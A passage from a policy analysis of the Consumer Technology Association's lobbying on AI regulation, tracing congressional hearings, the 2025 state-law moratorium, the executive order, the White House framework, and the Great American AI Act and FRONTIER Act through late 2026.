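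The evidence on Europe is weaker. When Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, asked about the chilling effect of European regulation, Fabrizio said it was why Europe produces fewer "unicorns", startups worth more than $1 billion. The AI Act can't explain that gap, which is much older than the law. The act took effect only in August 2024, and many of its deadlines had still not arrived a year later. The delayed features are better evidence, though her testimony does not name any. A defender of her argument could point to Europe's earlier privacy and competition rules, which have had longer to do damage.

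It is also unclear how far Europe's experience applies to American states. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told the May hearing that European law and the state laws had "nothing in common", because the states were targeting the worst actors and the riskiest uses. That overstates the difference, since Colorado's law, like Europe's, puts duties on developers and deployers of AI. CTA's 2023 framework did the same, so CTA cannot easily object to the general design.

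Fabrizio's testimony on China seems inconsistent with an earlier CTA statement. When Mace remarked that China, Russia and Iran have no guardrails, Fabrizio replied, "China does not have that." But Shapiro had told senators in 2023 that China's AI regulation "imposes significant obligations" on companies and users. Fabrizio may have meant that China has no patchwork of local laws, which would be a better argument for a single national rule than for a light one.

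Hammond, who said the most about competition with China, did not mention state laws. He thought the race depended on chips and electricity. He also wanted the government to monitor the most advanced AI systems in real time, as a matter of national security. Citing the research organization METR, he said the length of the tasks that AI agents can perform was doubling every four to seven months, and that officials needed early access to prepare. Congress could require that access and preempt state laws in the same bill. But Fabrizio's framework contained no such requirement, and officials would not learn what the next model can do from an "expectation" that companies test their products.

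Turner Lee defended the states, saying they had acted because Congress hadn't and that their attorneys general were trying to protect people from frauds such as scams that use cloned voices to ask grandparents for money. She thought it was too early for a national policy that limits the states, because they were still experimenting with consumer protection, but she agreed with Fabrizio that the country needs a federal privacy law. Tabin (2025), speaking for the bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures, also strongly opposed the moratorium, based on a resolution the group's members had approved unanimously.

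CTA's allies reply that a moratorium would not leave people unprotected. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which received one of CTA's small grants in 2024, told the May hearing that general laws would still apply. *Adam Thierer Testimony* quotes the Massachusetts attorney general as saying that existing consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws cover AI. This answers much of Turner Lee's point about scams, because fraud is illegal whether or not the voice is real. The argument is less convincing when a flawed system denies someone a loan. An anti-discrimination law may give that person a claim afterward, but it won't necessarily require the lender to test the system first or disclose that it used one.

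The length of the pause is harder to defend than the idea of a single rule. Representative Lori Trahan, who later wrote the Great American AI Act with Obernolte, agreed at the May hearing that a patchwork of state laws is bad for business and consumers, but she objected that a ten-year ban would give Congress another reason not to act. Thierer called the moratorium a "learning period" and compared it to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily barred certain state taxes. Congress kept extending that ban and made it permanent in 2016, so the precedent somewhat supports Trahan's objection.

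### What members asked Fabrizio

Members of both parties pressed Fabrizio hardest on jobs. When Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, asked whether AI would create more jobs than it displaced, she said yes. Subramanyam replied that he was seeing companies replace 40 people in an IT department with AI and about five people, and asked what the new jobs would be. Fabrizio suggested AI data scientists and AI ethicists, and recommended more training. In his closing remarks, Subramanyam said the graduates he met already had good technical skills and still couldn't find work.

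Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, cited a forecast that half of entry-level white-collar jobs would be gone within one to five years. "I do not think those jobs will be gone," Fabrizio said, adding that there would be different ones. Crane brought up the coal miners who had once been told to learn to code. Shapiro had conceded more in 2018, when he said that some jobs would disappear and many more would follow.

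The questions on preemption were friendly. Mace asked why the moratorium mattered, then defended it herself on the legal grounds that AI is commerce across state lines. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, agreed that strict rules can stifle innovation. Shontel Brown of Ohio, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, put all her questions to Turner Lee.

Burlison asked what a federal framework should contain, and Fabrizio said it should be technology-neutral, preemptive and risk-based, and should remove liability for companies that comply. When he asked for specific rules, she said, "I would love to get back to you with specifics." CTA had published specifics two years earlier, so she may not have had them to hand, or CTA may have become less keen to offer them. The only written follow-up questions that the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform lists are Brown's, to Turner Lee.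 The printed record doesn't list a reply from Fabrizio to Burlison, though she may have answered him privately.

No one asked Fabrizio which state laws conflict, or why Congress should return to a moratorium that the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill eleven weeks earlier (Proskauer, *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*). Mace also spent much of her second round asking Hammond how to keep advanced American chips out of China, and he urged the government not to approve their sale there. She didn't ask Fabrizio about this, although CTA had told the Judiciary subcommittee in April that overly restrictive export controls could hurt American companies and help foreign competitors.

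## What the association asked for in federal AI bills and what it got

CTA has most often asked Congress to override state AI laws, and Congress has not overridden any. Congress came closest in spring 2025, when the House passed a moratorium on state AI laws. Proposals since then have mostly moved away from CTA's position, and by late 2026 one sponsor of the leading House bill was rewriting it to leave stricter state laws in force.

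### The ten-year moratorium

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the moratorium on May 14, 2025, as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at AI, though general laws, such as those against fraud, would still have applied. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who works mostly on severe risks from advanced systems, wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Congress would have put "essentially nothing" in place of the state rules.

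Six days after the committee vote, CTA wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson to endorse the existing text. Three leaders of its Entrepreneur Council, but not Shapiro, signed the letter. The Consumer Technology Association's *CTA Letter to Speaker Johnson Endorsing State AI Moratorium* (2025) rejected the charge that the moratorium was a gift to "Big Tech", arguing that only the largest companies could afford to comply with 50 sets of rules. It also offered Congress CTA's own framework as one model for a federal law.

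The House passed the bill with the moratorium in it. On June 24 the Consumer Technology Association (2025) asked the Senate's leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer, to keep the moratorium. Shapiro signed this letter and tried to answer the main objection by arguing that states could still act against deception, discrimination and safety risks, provided they didn't single out AI. But the moratorium already exempted general laws, so he was not offering senators anything new.

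The moratorium drew unusually broad opposition. Consumer and civil rights groups called it "sweeping" in the National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, wrote to congressional leaders to supplement a bipartisan letter from state attorneys general (Weiser, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*). Republican governors praised the rest of the budget bill but asked Thune and Johnson to remove the moratorium (Republican Governors Association, *Republican Governors Praise One Big Beautiful Bill*). Their letter was probably the hardest to ignore, since Republicans controlled both chambers.

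The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin probably overstates how much senators disliked preemption, because some who favored it may have seen that it had already lost. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November. One option was to add it to the annual defense bill. In a November 26 letter, Representative Matsui and other House members opposed including a moratorium in that bill, as well as a planned executive order on the same subject (Office of Representative Matsui, 2025). Congress did not adopt the second moratorium either.

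### The executive order and the White House framework

President Trump signed the executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the money in BEAD, a federal broadband program.

Shapiro praised the order the same day as "a policy of preempting state and local AI laws" that would give companies "breathing room" (Consumer Technology Association, *AI Regulation Must Happen at the Federal Level, CTA CEO Says*, 2025). This overstates the order's effect, because the order does not itself preempt any state law, as VanDruff and Gorecki point out in *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). A state law stays in force until a court blocks it, the state changes it or Congress overrides it.

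The US Chamber of Commerce also praised the order that day but asked Congress to make the policy permanent (*U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations*, 2025). The Consumer Federation of America called the order a "last-ditch effort" after repeated failures in Congress (*CFA Statement on Trump's Executive Order on State AI Regulation*, 2025).

Colorado is the best candidate for a real effect. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and Colorado rewrote the law before any court had ruled. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which relies mainly on notices, on May 14, 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it drops many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State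 AI* (2026). CTA presumably welcomed the change, and its *Resources* page lists a May 2025 letter to Polis about the old law. But Polis had doubts about that law from the day he signed it, and others brought the lawsuits, so it is hard to tell how much CTA contributed.

In its framework of March 20, 2026, the White House recommended that Congress adopt a "minimally burdensome national standard". Under the framework, states could not regulate AI development or penalize developers when other people use their models illegally. States could still enforce general child-protection laws, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

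The administration's national AI framework is closer to CTA's wishes than any of the House bills that followed. It combines preemption with some protection from lawsuits, which Fabrizio had asked for in September. CTA "applauded" the framework in *One Nation, One Rulebook, CTA Lauds Administration's National AI Framework* (2026). It agreed that children need special protection and that harmful deepfakes should be regulated. It also wanted Congress to leave AI companies free to rely on fair use, the copyright rule that allows some copying without permission. EPIC called the framework "light on protection". The framework needs an act of Congress to become law, and Congress has not passed one.

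### The Great American AI Act

Obernolte and Trahan released their 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026, with two more members from each party. One of the Democrats was Suhas Subramanyam, who had pressed Fabrizio on jobs nine months earlier. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development here means a developer's work before release, such as training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to deploy.

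States could still have regulated how people and companies use AI. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, also lists product liability, civil rights, copyright and consumer privacy among the areas of law that would have remained in place. The overridden state laws would have included California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated content. The sponsors planned to "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, replacing them with similar national rules.

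The draft's national rules would have required frontier developers, the makers of the most advanced models, to publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks if their revenue exceeded $500 million a year. The draft counted a risk as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably kill or injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion. These developers would also have had to report safety incidents, submit to outside audits and hire a licensed "independent verification organization". An auditor would check whether a company followed the rules, while the verification organization would judge whether its safety measures were good enough. Penalties could reach $1 million a day.

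The draft's preemption would have helped CTA less than the term suggests. Fabrizio had asked for ten years of preemption and protection from liability for companies that comply, but the draft offered three years and left product liability unchanged. State laws on deepfakes or automated hiring mostly regulate how AI is used, so many of them would probably have survived. CTA's 2023 plan had also let companies certify themselves, which is much easier than satisfying a licensed third party.

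The draft would have given smaller members some relief by overriding AB 2013, which applies to developers of any size, while placing the new federal duties on large companies. It also called for replacing the watermarking rule with voluntary standards, which CTA generally prefers.

CTA welcomed the draft cautiously. In *CTA Welcomes Dedicated Bipartisan Collaboration on AI Policy* (2026), Fabrizio said it "helps advance the conversation" and that avoiding a patchwork was a key goal. She did not mention the audits or the three-year limit, or ask Congress to pass the draft. A year earlier, CTA had "enthusiastically" supported the moratorium.

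Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake" and that the draft turned a floor into a ceiling. ARI had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. In a letter quoted in the Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Joins Letter Calling on Congress to Reject the Great American Artificial* (2026), more than 130 organizations asked Congress to reject the draft and "set a strong federal floor" instead. Some industry and labor groups also objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

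Bullock thought the draft's federal safety rules were the best proposed so far, but that its preemption clause made it harmful on balance. No existing preemption law uses the clause's phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure which state laws the clause would override. He suggested that Congress override state laws on catastrophic risk only where it replaced them with strong federal rules.

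### The FRONTIER Act and its missing CTA statement

The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23 was much closer to that trade. The FRONTIER Act covers only developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. Its duties increase with the size of the company, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

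| Developer | Financial test, measured over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a licensed verification organization |

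The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. These provisions went far beyond the "baseline expectations" Fabrizio had described to Congress.

Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. It mainly targets the California, New York and Illinois safety laws. AB 2013 isn't about catastrophic risk, so it would presumably survive, and CTA's startups would lose the relief from it that the June draft would have given them. The three safety laws are about frontier models, so overriding them would mostly help the largest AI companies, although CTA usually argues for preemption on behalf of small ones.

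The new bill was better for CTA in one respect. The June draft's preemption would have expired after three years, but Section 9(b) has no end date. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the lack of an end date. It also objects that states would lose their powers immediately, while the market for verification organizations would take years to build.

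CTA appears to have taken no public position on the FRONTIER Act. Its lobbying reports are unlikely to show whether it has one, since they rarely include positions. One plausible reason is that the bill would leave most of CTA's members alone and heavily regulate a few very large companies, which makes a common position hard to agree on. CTA may also have seen little reason to spend effort on a bill that gave it so little.

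Trahan then reversed the preemption clause. On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won the House, she released an outline of an updated bill with "floor preemption", as described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CTA would get a national minimum, but its members would still have to follow California's rules where they were stricter. The opening of Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, calls the bill "her updated" act and says the full text will come later, but doesn't show whether Obernolte agrees.

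### Did CTA influence Obernolte?

The timing suggests that CTA may have influenced Obernolte's draft. On January 14, 2026, CTA sent a statement to the subcommittee he chairs, asking for a national framework to replace the patchwork of state AI laws. It gave him an award on April 21, and six weeks later he released a draft that would preempt state laws.

But Obernolte already favored preemption. Bullock calls him a longtime advocate of it, and he supported the moratorium in 2025. He also spent months looking for a Democrat to join him before Trahan agreed, so he was very likely working on a bill before the award. Trahan's position changed more in 2026, and she attributed her support to Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos, an AI model with unprecedented abilities in hacking and cyberdefense.

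CTA could still have affected the wording. Good evidence would be a passage that matched CTA's language, a change that followed its comments, or an acknowledgment from a sponsor. None of these has come to light, and there are better signs of other people's influence:

- Some of the draft's transparency rules copy California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to Bullock.
- The line between developing AI and using it resembles the White House framework, which came out eleven weeks before the draft.
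- A coalition had asked Congress on January 28 to preempt certain state AI laws temporarily, in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026). The three-year limit is closer to that request than to CTA's.
- Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, credited "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" with improving the July bill, in Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). He did not mention industry.

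CTA's *Lobbying Report* for January to March has general entries on AI but doesn't mention the draft, which first appears in the next quarter's report. CTA could still have discussed the draft earlier, since it wasn't public until June and the general entries could cover those conversations. Both reports also list the renewal of a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, which the June draft would have extended through fiscal 2035. This overlap is weak evidence that CTA influenced the draft, because the law was expiring and many other companies had reasons to want it renewed.

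CTA can plausibly claim, at most, that it encouraged a lawmaker who already agreed with it. That encouragement may have helped him persist through those months without a Democratic partner, but it would not show in the bill's text.

### Other AI bills in the lobbying reports

CTA's position on most of the other bills is unclear. In its *Lobbying Report* for April to June, it listed the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips after export, but did not say whether it supported or opposed the bill. CTA warned the House Judiciary subcommittee in 2025 about overly restrictive export controls, which suggests it would be wary of the bill, but that warning was general.

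The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) listed the SELF DRIVE Act. Its *Resources* page also includes a coalition letter for a January 2026 House hearing on the bill, and CTA's own letter for a Senate hearing on self-driving vehicles a month later. The letters' titles don't indicate what changes, if any, CTA wanted. CTA also listed the National Commission on Robotics Act without stating a position.

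### Prospects in the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act had been referred to two House committees but had not advanced further when LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) recorded its status. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, it will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

That is bad news for anyone who wants a ceiling. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new Congress to favor heavy regulation, but notes that any bill must survive a veto by a president who prefers a light touch. Londono sees an opening for compromise. Stalemate seems at least as likely, and it would be bad for CTA because a veto can stop a strict federal law but can't remove the state laws CTA has been complaining about since 2023.

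The disagreement over preemption had not narrowed much by December. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), another technology trade group, represented the industry at a Washington conference on December 1. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective", and that the question is whether the country has a harmonized approach. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, replied that Congress could get consistency by matching the strongest state protections. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah, opposed broad preemption and plans to bring back a state bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols.

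Some large companies might accept Butler's version of consistency, since a strong enough federal floor would give states less reason to add their own rules. But that version is hard to reconcile with the light framework CTA wants.

| Measure | CTA's position | Effect on state AI laws | Other groups | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI moratorium (2025) | Strong support | No enforcement of AI-specific laws for ten years | Republican governors, state attorneys general and consumer groups against | Passed the House; Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
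| Executive order (December 2025) | Praise | Lawsuits and lost broadband money, but no direct preemption | US Chamber of Commerce for; EPIC and Consumer Federation of America against | Colorado replaced its law before a court ruled |
| White House framework (March 2026) | Praise | Would bar states from regulating AI development | EPIC against | Congress has not enacted it |
| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Welcome, without endorsement | Three-year ceiling on laws about AI development | More than 130 organizations against | Sponsors drew a narrower bill from it |
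| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | None made public | Permanent ceiling in three areas of catastrophic-risk law | ARI wanted major changes | No committee vote recorded |
| Trahan's outline (November 2026) | None made public | Floor; stricter state laws survive | Close to what consumer groups had asked for in June | Full text still to come |
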